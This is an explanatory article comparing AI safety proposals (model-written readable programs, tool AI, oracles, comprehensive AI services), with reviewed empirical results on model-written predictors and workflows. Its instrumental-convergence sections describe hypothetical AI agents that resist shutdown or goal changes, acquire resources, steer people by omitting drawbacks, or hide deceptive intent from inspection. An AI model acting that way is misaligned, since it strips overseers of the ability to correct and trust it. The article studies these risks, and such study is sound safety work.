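# Generated transparent artifacts compared with tool AI, oracles and comprehensive AI services

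## Agents, goals and autonomy: what these proposals try to limit

Generated transparent artifacts, tool AI, oracles and comprehensive AI services are four proposals for getting useful work out of highly capable AI without deploying a general-purpose autonomous agent. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting to what happens. Many AI safety researchers think a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goal could do great and lasting harm.

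A generated transparent artifact is a readable program, rule set or simple statistical model that an AI model writes to do a job in its place. The AI model that writes it, called the generator, would usually be a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time.

Tool AI works out and displays options, while people decide and act. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012, using Google Maps as an example. The software scores the routes, and the driver picks one and drives.

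An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It might know far more than the people who consult it, and its designers rely on this restriction to keep it safe.

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of general AI ability as a growing collection of bounded services, including services that build new ones. Drexler (2019) proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to the idea of a single, all-purpose machine mind. In this model, agents are one kind of product the services can provide, but they are optional.

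### What an agent is

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A large language model on its own turns text into more text, so it fits this description poorly. It fits better once developers build it into what researchers call a language agent. A person states an objective in ordinary words, the model drafts a plan, the surrounding software carries it out, and the results go back to the model, which revises the plan and continues.

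"Goal" and "belief" are technical words here and don't imply feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make sense as ways to win. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word "drive" for the same reason. Filing a tax return helps most people get most of what they want by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one.

Businesses already use agents, and large businesses use them much more than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents reported scaling agents that write software. Survey results depend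 a good deal on how the question is worded. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

### Persistent goals and deployed autonomy

A system can have persistent goals without deployed autonomy, and vice versa, but discussions of dangerous agents often conflate the two. A persistent goal is an aim that a system keeps across tasks and occasions, which gives it reason to act now for later advantage. Deployed autonomy is how much a system in use can do without a person approving each step.

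A thermostat has autonomy but no persistent goal. It switches the heating on and off all winter without anyone approving it, but it only compares the present temperature with a setting, and it could not gain anything next month by behaving differently today. A financial adviser who secretly wants clients to buy one firm's funds has a persistent goal but no autonomy, since the clients make every decision and the adviser executes no trades. Over the years, the adviser still shifts money toward that firm by choosing what to mention. Software could do the same. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback a person would have cared about.

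Some systems would combine the two properties. Drexler gives the example of a learning system with read and write access to the internet, set to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit by betting that a share price will fall, then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid to make it fall.

Goal-directedness and autonomy both come in degrees. A translation program's aim lasts for one sentence, a coding agent's for an afternoon, and the adviser's for a career. Autonomy is easier to measure, for example by counting the steps a system takes before a person intervenes. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% limited their agents to ten or fewer such steps. Neither property is the same as ability. *Engineering the future*, a recent defence of tool AI by Keep The Future Human, gives two examples. A bot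 that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while the Go-playing program AlphaGo is extremely capable within one game.

The distinction between goals and autonomy matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Requiring a manager's signature on every action reduces a system's autonomy, but a system with its own agenda can still pursue it through the advice it gives. Wiping the system's memory after each short task makes a long-term goal harder to sustain, but a system that can act without approval may still delete the wrong database during the task.

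### Why a persistent goal might be dangerous

The basic argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), and Bostrom gave it the form that most later writers discuss. The argument starts from any final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, that extends some way into the future.

In many situations an agent can do more for its goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. It will also do more for the goal if its future self still has the same goal, so it has a reason to prevent people from altering it. Money, computing power and energy are useful for almost any project, so it has a reason to acquire them. The agent does not need to value survival or wealth in themselves. These are instrumental goals, useful only as means. Bostrom called the thesis instrumental convergence because many final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

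The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. This harmless-looking goal gives the robot reasons to break into computers and rob banks, according to Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

The step about shutdown is nearly true by definition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a system to keep operating for some period, stopping the system before that period ends must reduce how far it achieves the goal. The paper also acknowledges that this reasoning gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so does not predict what a system will do.

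Tarsney formalises the argument by treating the agent's final goal as unknown. A utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An instrumental goal counts as convergent if most such functions make it rational to pursue. For example, an agent might have to choose between accepting shutdown, which leads to one fixed outcome, and staying on, which lets it pick either of two other outcomes. If all rankings of the three outcomes are equally likely, the agent must stay on to get its favourite two times in three. With *n* outcomes available after staying on, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1), so an action that keeps more options open is rational under more goals.

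Tarsney lists two further premises that the argument needs to get from this kind of incentive to a catastrophe. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed the tendency. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this premise, since it says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent system need not be benevolent. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a reason to seek power would endanger humanity.

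### How far the argument reaches

Philosophers dispute how much of this holds. The toy calculation assumes an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal, but developers who have trained a system toward particular behaviour know something about it. *The Veto Variable* reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen goals bias an agent toward certain choices but do not guarantee them.

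Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe must therefore show that agents would pursue power, and would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks the leading defences fail to show this. He also argues that language models understand human purposes far better than the simple game-playing systems in the usual examples of misdirected goals. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak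 evidence, since an answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about conduct over a long task with real tools, but his distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do does not depend on it.

Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals contains an element of truth, but he also proves that no notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face unless one knows something about its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom also qualifies the claim, noting that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it or has rivals of similar strength.

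Drexler's objection matters most for the four proposals. He accepts instrumental convergence, but only for goals "of indefinite scope and duration". A translation system's only goal is to translate the text it is given. Seizing a data centre would not help it finish the sentence, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in this way.

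Bostrom had already described a problem with a simple version of this reply. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, count them again to be surer of the number, then build better instruments and recount. It would keep acquiring resources for this as long as nothing else scored higher. Drexler's services differ because using more time and resources counts against them, so optimising them removes wasted effort. A boundary therefore has to cover time and resources as well as the size of the target.

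It is also uncertain whether developers who try to build bounded systems will succeed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, whatever their developers intended.

### Design time and run time

Design time is when a person or a model writes a system and people check it, and run time is when the system is in use. A language agent does much of its reasoning at run time. The model decides what to do in each new case, so a person who wants to check a decision must do so while the work waits.

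Trooskens and colleagues observe that many business workflows require intelligence to design but not to execute repeatedly. For example, a language model could write code for a company that checks each invoice against an order, sends mismatches to a clerk and passes the rest for payment. Staff could read the code and test it on old invoices before using it on new ones. The code would then apply the same rules to every invoice, and the model would make none of the decisions at run time. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) notes that errors in this kind of code are ordinary programming errors, which someone can find and fix.

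Fixed rules can't handle some steps, such as reading every badly scanned invoice. For these steps, the code may contain a bounded model call, a fixed point where it uses a language model to get one narrow output, such as the total due, in a set format. The code then controls how that output is used.

Drexler similarly separates developing a service from providing it. A program that translates for the public does not need the machinery that built it, and developers can test a stable product at length before release. This separation limits what acts in the world at run time, but not what the builder might do during development.

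### Five questions for each proposal

The same five questions apply to all four proposals and bring out where they differ.

1. What is deployed? A frontier model, a small specialised model and a page of code may all do the same job, and they differ greatly in what else they could do.
2. What does it optimise, and for how long? The answer shows whether there is room for a persistent goal. A system that scores one route and stops has less room than one with a year-long target.
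3. Who carries out the actions? This is the question about deployed autonomy. Human approval costs time and money, which is one reason *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* expects agents to win in competition.
4. Who can change it? Some systems go on learning in use, or can rewrite themselves. Others stay as they are until a person edits them, and it then matters whether that person can understand what they are editing.
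5. What capable system must exist behind it? A harmless product may need a powerful builder, and the builder may have some of the properties that the product lacks.

These proposals try to improve on the ordinary language agent, in which the frontier model itself acts in the world through surrounding software. The model works toward the user's objective for as long as the task lasts, while keeping any tendencies it acquired in training. A person may approve all of its actions, a few or none. The developer can retrain the model, but nobody can open it and correct one faulty rule, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that people cannot read as instructions.

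## The proposal to have a model write a readable system

If nobody can read a model's billions of numbers, developers could ask it to write a program that people can read, and use that program in place of the model. Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, set out this idea in a short blog post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023). Segerie and Gédéon turned a similar idea into a development method in *From Deep Learning to Constructability* (2024) and built a small prototype at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation.

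### A fourth way to trust an answer

Anyone patient enough can check a mathematical proof line by line, so its author's honesty doesn't matter. But to know whether a chess move suggested by a grandmaster is good, a person must either play very well or trust the grandmaster's skill and motives. Skalse compares this to the difference between the complexity classes NP and EXP in computer science. A computer can quickly check a solution to a problem in NP, even if finding one seems to take very long, as with a huge sudoku. EXP is larger and includes problems for which nobody knows a quick check.

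Much of the work people want from AI, in business, politics or engineering, is more like the chess move. Skalse lists three existing ways to gain confidence in an AI's answer. People can check the answer themselves, which loses much of the benefit of automation. They can learn to trust the network by studying its insides or trying hard to make it misbehave. Or they can learn to trust the training process that produced the network.

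In his fourth way, the trained network writes a readable program that produces the answers, instead of producing them itself as it normally would. Someone who has checked the program can then rely on its chess moves without trusting the network or being able to judge each move.

His main example is medical advice. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that never recommends homeopathy. Its developers can train a language model not to recommend it, and testers can try to trick the model. They will end up fairly confident but not certain, since they can't try every input. Alternatively, the language model could write an expert system, a program made of explicit rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suggest this treatment". Every treatment the program can suggest appears in its rules, so if an inspector checks them all and finds no homeopathic remedy, the program can't recommend one,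 whatever a patient asks.

This property is unusually easy to check because it concerns only the list of possible outputs. Skalse also wants the advice to be truthful, which depends on the conditions attached to each treatment. To check whether the program ever suggests a dangerous dose of a drug for someone with weak kidneys, an inspector must read every rule that leads to that drug and know enough medicine to judge them. The comparison with proofs is weaker here because a proof checker has an exact statement to check against, and nobody has one for good medical advice.

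Patients also describe their symptoms in their own words, which simple rules handle badly. A bounded model call could translate these descriptions into standard terms. The rules would still control the output, so the ban on homeopathy would hold, but a mistranslation could lead to the wrong treatment.

### Does a readable program exist?

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do the job of a chief executive, but he argues that if none can, the rival approach of mechanistic interpretability can't fully explain a network that does the job either. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers what computation it performs. If researchers fully interpreted a network that could run a company, they would know every step from its inputs to its decisions, and could write those steps down as a program. So a readable program exists for any task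 done by a network that people can fully interpret.

The inference works in a small case. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, describes a network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on only a fraction of the possible pairs, for example 30%. At first it memorised these and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it fairly suddenly began to get the unseen pairs right. Researchers who examined its internal numbers found that it learned to represent each number as a position on a circle and to add positions using trigonometry. Anyone can write that procedure as a program, although a programmer given the same task would have written one line of code without trigonometry.

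The inference is sound if a full interpretation means an understanding of the whole computation. An interpretability researcher might be content with much less, such as a reliable way to detect lying, which would not provide a program. Even a full interpretation only shows that a program exists. The program could still be too long to read, too hard to find or too much work to write.

Length is a problem because people can understand every part of a program and still not understand the whole. Kellogg (2023), in *LLMs are Interpretable*, makes this point about decision trees, a standard example of a readable model. He can follow 3 decisions but probably not 3,000. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would have about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, which they give as the size of Apple's macOS.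 They find this encouraging because people wrote macOS. But a reviewer who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than three years to read them all.

Finding the program may be harder than knowing it exists. A computer can quickly show that a 300-digit number has factors without finding any of them. The most general way to look for a program is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal from the 1960s that considers every possible program and favours the shortest that fit the data. No computer can carry it out, and as *Deep learning as program synthesis* notes, even approximate versions are exponentially slow. A language model has a big advantage over blind search because it has learned from human code. Skalse treats it as an open empirical question whether a model can write programs for everything it can do itself. People can't do this. For example, they recognise faces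 easily, but nobody can write rules that do it as well. Replying to a comment, Skalse accepted that a readable program might exist and still be "infeasibly difficult to find", even with powerful AI helping.

Interpretability isn't a shortcut here, because it is guaranteed to yield a program only after someone has finished interpreting the network, and the proposal is meant to avoid that work.

Skalse is more optimistic about the labour required. He thinks the main problem with older, hand-written AI was how much work it took, more than how well it performed. A large team of experts spent four years on Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He guesses that someone could now get similar results in an afternoon by adapting GPT-2, a small early language model. But a fleet of language models could put 1,000 subjective years of programming into a readable system over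 a weekend. People would then have little work to do in writing the system, but reviewing it would still take them a lot of work unless models did most of that too, in which case people would have to trust the reviewing models.

### Objections from readers

A commenter on Skalse's post offered a version of his argument that is about difficulty instead of existence. Producing some program that performs about as well as a given network, and explaining that program, can't be harder than explaining the network itself, because the explained network would qualify as such a program. It may be much easier, because the writer can choose a design that is simple to explain. The one-line program for remainders is an extreme example of such a design.

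The same commenter doubted that a fully readable program could play chess at the highest level. Strong play probably involves valuing odd features of a position only because they correlate with winning. The commenter suggested a mixed program, in which language models would write 1,000 small functions that each detect one feature, such as whether White still has both bishops. A neural network would use their outputs to score positions, while ordinary code searched through possible moves. The network could then be smaller, which would leave less to explain.

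Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some unreadable parts, at least in some fields. He was less worried about rules that rest only on statistics, because a rule like "When solving a maze, start from the end" is clear even to someone who can't say why it works. That is reasonable for a single rule, but he extended it to large collections of simple rules, where Kellogg's point about size applies.

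A commenter called Beren raised a more basic objection. Writing the code for a general intelligence probably requires having one already, so the proposal doesn't avoid building one. Skalse replied that this was obviously true, but that he had never aimed to avoid it. He wanted a way to get trustworthy systems out of an untrusted model, which leaves the problem of [confining that model and catching flaws it hides in its code](#).

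Beren also suspected that intelligence is messy at every level. Every known example, from brains to neural networks, is a huge mass of optimised computation rather than a set of tidy rules. Skalse again answered that full interpretability would then fail too. This shows only that his proposal is no worse off than a rival, and both could fail. *Deep learning as program synthesis* offers some direct evidence against Beren's view. It describes an image-recognition network in which the dog-head detector takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. But the essay only hypothesises that networks generally learn structures like this, and its best-understood example is the toy network that adds numbers.

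Another reader asked for a single interesting task where an expert system would be more robust than a modest neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. In tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, this reader expected programmers to keep adding rules for endless edge cases until the rules interacted in unexpected ways. Skalse had no example. He said that some loss of performance was acceptable, and that the program did not have to be an expert system so long as it was transparent. His argument about cheap labour doesn't answer the objection, since a thousand years of programming could also produce far more interacting rules. Only [measured results](#) on particular tasks could settle the question.

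### Building a system through reviewed edits

Segerie and Gédéon call their method constructability, or "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program, laid out so that other programmers can see which lines would change before they accept it. In deep learning, an algorithm instead corrects mistakes by slightly adjusting all of the network's numbers after each error, and nobody can say what a particular adjustment was for.

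Under constructability, developers begin with a simple program. When it fails at something, a language model proposes an edit. Other models review the edit, automatic tests check the affected parts, and people can inspect it before it is added to the program. The version history shows where each change came from and why it was made. Developers release the program once all of it has passed review, and it does not learn during use. Where plain code can't do a job, developers may use small neural networks with very narrow tasks.

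Proponents expect a readable system to expose bad aims. In a well-known story, a government pays for dead cobras and people start breeding cobras to collect the money. A trained network might discover a trick like this without anyone noticing. In a readable program, a reviewer could find the part that defines the system's goal and see that it rewards such a trick.

A readable program can still be an agent with a persistent goal. The original title of the post included the words "Plainly-coded AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). The authors wrote in the discussion below the post that a fully autonomous AGI would be too dangerous even if it were transparent. Review helps people notice a dangerous design, but they still have to decide not to release it.

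### Three precedents

The best evidence offered for the proposal is Stockfish, a chess program that became far stronger than any human without deep learning. Volunteers and developers improved it through small edits, and an automatic system tested them. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 on the Elo scale for chess strength, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. So a program can become superhuman without becoming enormous. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a computer can test an edit by playing many games and counting the wins. Stockfish's developers also did eventually add a neural network, in 2020.

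Eureka uses a language model to write reward functions, short programs that score a robot's behaviour while it learns. In an earlier experiment, researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. The backflip it produced was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements, which suggested that code could not capture what makes a backflip good. Eureka's functions later outperformed those of human experts and stayed short as they improved. But they only score behaviour, while Segerie and Gédéon want models to write all of the code that produces it.

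Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, is closer to Segerie and Gédéon's plan. A language model writes small functions for skills and saves them in a library, where people can read them. But Voyager writes new functions as it plays, whereas they would finish the library first, remove skills such as "Combat humans", and release only what remained.

None of the three shows that plain code can replace deep learning on tasks like image recognition or the board game Go, where hand-written programs did badly. The authors call this their central crux. They point out that human programmers are slow, and cite a forecast that a future model could do 1.8 million years of human work. They roughly estimate that Google's entire codebase took 0.6 million years. They concede that writing a Go program as good as AlphaZero, the deep learning system that mastered Go and chess, might be much harder than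 rewriting that codebase.

### The flower prototype

To try out part of the method, Segerie and Gédéon built a program to recognise flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They divided the flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into a disk and the petals around it. Software cut the photographs into segments, and they trained a tiny neural network to recognise each part. Another small network combined the petal and disk detectors into a flower-head detector, which was right 85% of the time. The leaf and stem detectors reached about 90%.

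The complete readable system was right 76% of the time on a set with equal numbers of flower and non-flower pictures, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary neural network with three layers and 1,000 parameters (the numbers it learns in training) was right 92% of the time, so the readable system made three times as many errors. An early version of the post gave the readable system's score as 79%.

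Some results were encouraging. Replacing the petal detector with one trained separately did not noticeably reduce accuracy. It was also possible to see which part had failed on a given picture. In one case the petal detector worked and the disk detector didn't, so it was clear that the disk detector needed fixing.

The prototype tested whether people can split a recognition task into separate parts, but not whether a language model can write those parts as plain code, since each detector was still a small neural network. It was also not very automatic. The hope was that language models would sort the image segments, but they were too unreliable, so the segments were sorted by hand.

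Gédéon later described a more awkward problem in the discussion of a funding request, Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*. Even a one-layer network can adapt to a part beneath it that has learned the wrong thing. If the "petal" detector really responds to white patches, the layer above may learn to use them, and the system will still score well. A reviewer who trusted the label would then misunderstand the program. This had already happened once in the prototype before it was corrected. Good overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that each part does what its name suggests.

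### The authors' own concerns

Segerie and Gédéon describe their post as armchair reasoning and think their case for safety is weaker than their case for feasibility. Their plan needs a powerful coding model that developers keep confined and an international agreement that laboratories will not release such models directly. They call that agreement very unstable and note that the world does not seem to be heading toward it.

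They also assume that they can neglect deep deception, in which a system's harmful intentions stay hidden even from careful inspection. The only way they know to rule it out in a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. They aim for readable code because they expect it to be far easier than proof. They propose heavy testing instead, citing the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

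A program could also pursue the wrong target, such as "go to the right" when its designers meant "reach the coin". According to the proposal, simulating the program, rewriting its code and having language models explain it can prevent this. If the proposal succeeded, thieves could steal the code of a powerful system and use it. Plain code might also run much faster than neural networks or learn from much less data, which could speed up AI progress in a way that people would struggle to control.

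In the discussion below the post, the authors described three long-term paths. The first leads to something like CAIS, with many narrow programs that work together. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, and no ability to hurt anyone. They rated this path very feasible and very safe, though unstable in the very long run.

On the proposal's "liberation" path, a model would write a plain-code replacement for a model more advanced than itself, and developers could eventually stop using deep learning. The proposal describes this path as feasible but unsafe. On the "guided meditation" path, people and models would take an existing network apart piece by piece over many rounds until only code remained. The proposal describes this path as fairly safe but very hard.

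The choice of path greatly affects what people would deploy. A dishwashing function has little room for a persistent goal, but a plain-code replacement for a frontier model might have as much room for one as the original, and people would have to rely on reading the code to notice it.

### What happened next

Segerie and Gédéon asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. They wanted to recognise five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, rebuild the early image-recognition network AlexNet in a fully explainable form, and try the same approach on a language model for code. They promised to publish their results by July 2024 whatever happened. Manifund lists the request as not funded, with $0 raised.

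One sympathetic commenter there expected the project to fail, thinking that fully plain-coded systems were impractical for the kinds of AI that people worry about most and that splitting one large model into several smaller ones would be more useful. Gédéon predicted that the first splits would reduce performance the most, and the commenter agreed. The authors wrote that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that none of their lines of work produced useful results.

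The experimental work seems to have stopped there. In December 2026, the latest activity on Gédéon's Manifund profile was an upload, made more than two years earlier, of the prototype's scripts and data. Segerie and Gédéon did present the method in an online seminar, and a listing for the talk, *Constructability* (2026), appeared in February 2026. Skalse wrote in 2023 that he was developing his own version and expected to publish once his thesis allowed. He finished his doctorate in 2025, co-founded a startup and then joined King's College London, where his staff profile lists logic and symbolic AI among his interests.

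The physicist Max Tegmark has since proposed a stricter form of the strategy in *Provably Safe AI* (2025). Instead of deploying their most powerful networks, developers would have them write software with a mathematical proof that it does what people specified. A checking program of about 300 lines can confirm the proof, so nobody needs to read the code. Skalse's comparison with proofs then holds again, but only for tasks that someone can specify exactly.

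Tegmark also disagrees with Beren about the effect of greater intelligence. Cats can't write down anything they know, but people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so a superintelligent network would be very good at putting its knowledge into code. His evidence so far comes from tests of a different skill, in which his group had models write programs and proofs to match human specifications. Success rates ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language. A model can do this well and still be unable to turn its own knowledge of faces, or of running a company, into code.

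## What model-written predictors and workflows have achieved

Later trials tested whether a language model could write the parts of a recognition system as plain code, which the flower prototype had not tested. In some, a model wrote a predictor, a program that estimates something unknown from data, such as who will win a chess game. In others, it wrote a workflow, the series of steps a business repeats for every invoice or bank statement.

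### Growing a decision tree from written features

A decision tree applies one test after another, such as whether White is ahead by more than three points of material, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. It needs useful quantities to test, called features. A tree given only the piece on each of the 64 squares does badly, because no single square indicates much about who is winning. The total value of each side's pieces is a much better feature, and a programmer can compute it in a few lines of code.

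Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had language models write features like this by the hundred. They call the resulting predictors LeaPR models, short for learned programmatic representations. Their more successful algorithm, D-ID3, adapts a method from the 1980s that builds trees out of a fixed list of features:

1. Start with a tree that is a single leaf containing all the training examples.
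2. Find the leaf that accounts for the largest share of the tree's errors.
3. Send a language model the series of tests leading to that leaf, along with some of the examples that end up there and their correct answers. Request new features that would tell these examples apart, each written as a Python function that turns an example into a number.
4. Run the new functions on the examples in the leaf, together with functions written earlier for the branches above it. Choose the function and cut-off value that split the examples into the two most uniform groups.
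5. Replace the leaf with that test and two new leaves, and go back to step 2.

The features become more specific as the tree grows, because the examples in each leaf become more alike. One early chess feature added up the value of the pieces in 6 lines of code. A late one took 51 lines to measure how close each side's pawns were to promotion, giving more weight to pawns with no enemy pawn in their way.

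After up to 1,000 rounds, Poesia and Sampaio keep the functions and discard the tree. They then use the functions to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 new trees. The most expensive runs cost between $0.50 and $5 in model fees, so Skalse was right that a model's programming labour would be cheap.

### Chess

The predictors learned to reproduce Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning, using positions from the website Lichess as training data. To choose a move, a predictor scored the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best score. Poesia and Sampaio counted how often that move matched Stockfish's first choice. They compared LeaPR with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

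| Predictor | Training positions | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 11.4% |
| Random forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 14.5% |
| Best LeaPR model | 200,000 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 500 million | 58.5% |

The forest matched Stockfish more than twice as often with the written features as with the raw board. It also did slightly better than a transformer trained on 250 times as much data, although the lead was only about 32 moves on a test set of 1,000 positions. The transformer kept improving with more data, while the forest gained almost nothing beyond 200,000 positions. Another version of the transformer, trained on 15 billion examples to score moves directly, matched Stockfish 63.5% of the time and played at grandmaster level.

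A commenter on Skalse's post suggested a similar mixed program, but with a neural network where this design uses decision trees. The commenter doubted that readable code could play at the highest level, and these results don't contradict that.

LeaPR models with features from GPT-4o mini, an older language model, estimated winning chances as well as the others but picked Stockfish's move only about 17% of the time. Apparently, a predictor can be good at telling won positions from lost ones and still be bad at ranking positions one move apart. The models' accuracy on the task they were trained for was therefore a poor guide to how well they would choose moves.

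### Images and text

Written features helped much less with images. LeaPR was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format. The best LeaPR model labelled 96.9% of the digits and 88.5% of the clothes correctly, compared with 98.8% and 90.9% for the best neural network. A random forest that used only the brightness of each pixel reached 95.6% and 88.3%, so the written features added 1.3 points on digits and 0.2 on clothes. The other three LeaPR versions did worse than this random forest on both datasets.

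The language model was at a disadvantage here because it received only the class names, not the pictures. It proposed counting the loose ends of the pen strokes to separate 8s from 5s. Poesia and Sampaio also describe a more general limit, which is that each function works directly on the raw input and none builds on another's output. Neural networks, such as the one with the dog-head detector, get much of their power from layers that build on one another.

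LeaPR models did better on text. The best one scored 98.8 at telling human from AI writing in a collection of essays, stories and news articles, while Ghostbuster, a specialised detector, scored 99.0. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a detector raises false alarms or misses cases.

Because people could read the features, they could see what the score depended on. One of the most important features was the share of quotation marks that were curly. Human texts tended to use only curly marks or only straight ones, while AI texts often mixed them. Another was the share of the text inside parentheses, and nearly every text with more than 10% was human. These look like quirks of one collection, so the detector might well fail on a newer AI model or on text pasted through a word processor, a risk that people could not see from the score of 98.8 alone.

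### Writing one rule at a time

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system meant to produce much smaller programs. A language model receives up to 100 labelled examples and writes a single rule. Ordinary code tests the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and then gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, so that the next request to the model draws mostly on those.

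In one run, the model wrote rules to predict which customers would leave a phone company. One rule picks out customers who have fibre-optic internet, a month-to-month contract and payment by electronic check. Each accepted rule gets a number of votes, α = ½ ln((*p* + ε)/(*q* + ε)), where *p* is the total weight of the examples the rule gets right, *q* is the total for those it gets wrong, and ε is a small constant. For this rule *p* was 0.204 and *q* was 0.043, so it got about 0.76 votes. The weight of the customers it classified correctly then fell by about half, and the weight of those it misclassified roughly doubled. To classify a new customer, the program adds up the votes of the rules that apply and compares the sum with a default, without using a language model.

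On tabular data about income, loans, reoffending and similar matters, the gains over older methods were small. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5%. SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that uses statistics to search for rules, had an error of 23.4% when it was limited, like CLIPPER, to samples of 100, and 22.0% when it could search all the data. Including some statistics from the full data in CLIPPER's requests reduced its error to 21.7%. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER again had the lower error.

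The language model's advantage seems to come partly from the meaning of the column names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced names such as "marital status" with meaningless codes, the average error with 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

CLIPPER did much better on text. Across five collections of messages and reviews, its error with 750 training examples was 14.8%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other rule and tree learners. The language model may have seen these public collections in training, so Kumar and colleagues added one whose labels came out after that training. CLIPPER's lead was smaller there, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4%.

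CLIPPER's rules for judging whether a review is positive were wrong on 19% of Amazon reviews, 20% of Yelp reviews and 25% of film reviews. These results partly answer the reader of Skalse's post who expected rules to fail at this task. The error was only 2% for spam text messages, where a few telltale patterns help a lot. The comparisons were with other rule learners, so they don't show how much accuracy people would lose by using the rules instead of a language model that reads each review.

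In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the procedure around the model affected the error more than the choice of model did. With 1,200 examples, the error was 22.4% when the model wrote one rule at a time and 24.8% when the same model wrote a complete classifier in one go. Swapping in five other models, including one with 9 billion parameters, changed the error by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the generator does not have to be a frontier model for predictors of this size.

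### Workflows that run without a model

Trooskens and colleagues tested whether generated code could take over business tasks from a language model. Their system gives the generator little freedom. Programmers supply tested templates for jobs such as reading a database or retrying a failed request, and the generator fills in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code must then pass four stages of validation:

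- **Security:** scanning programs look for known weaknesses, such as passwords left in the code.
- **Syntax:** automatic checks confirm that the code is well formed and handles the right types of data.
- **Execution:** the code runs on test cases in an isolated environment.
- **Accuracy:** its outputs must match a set of known correct answers.

If the code fails a stage, the generator receives the error and tries again.

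The first test used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each task contains a request in ordinary language, and a correct response picks the right software function and fills in the right values. The generated code completed 384 tasks (96%) with no model at run time. The accuracy stage caught the other 16 before deployment. These programs had passed the other three stages because they ran without errors, but they produced wrong values. A company without a good set of known answers to check against would have deployed them.

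Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, the word fragments that language model providers charge for. Having the model handle a request directly took 552 tokens, so the code breaks even after about 17 uses (9,600/552).

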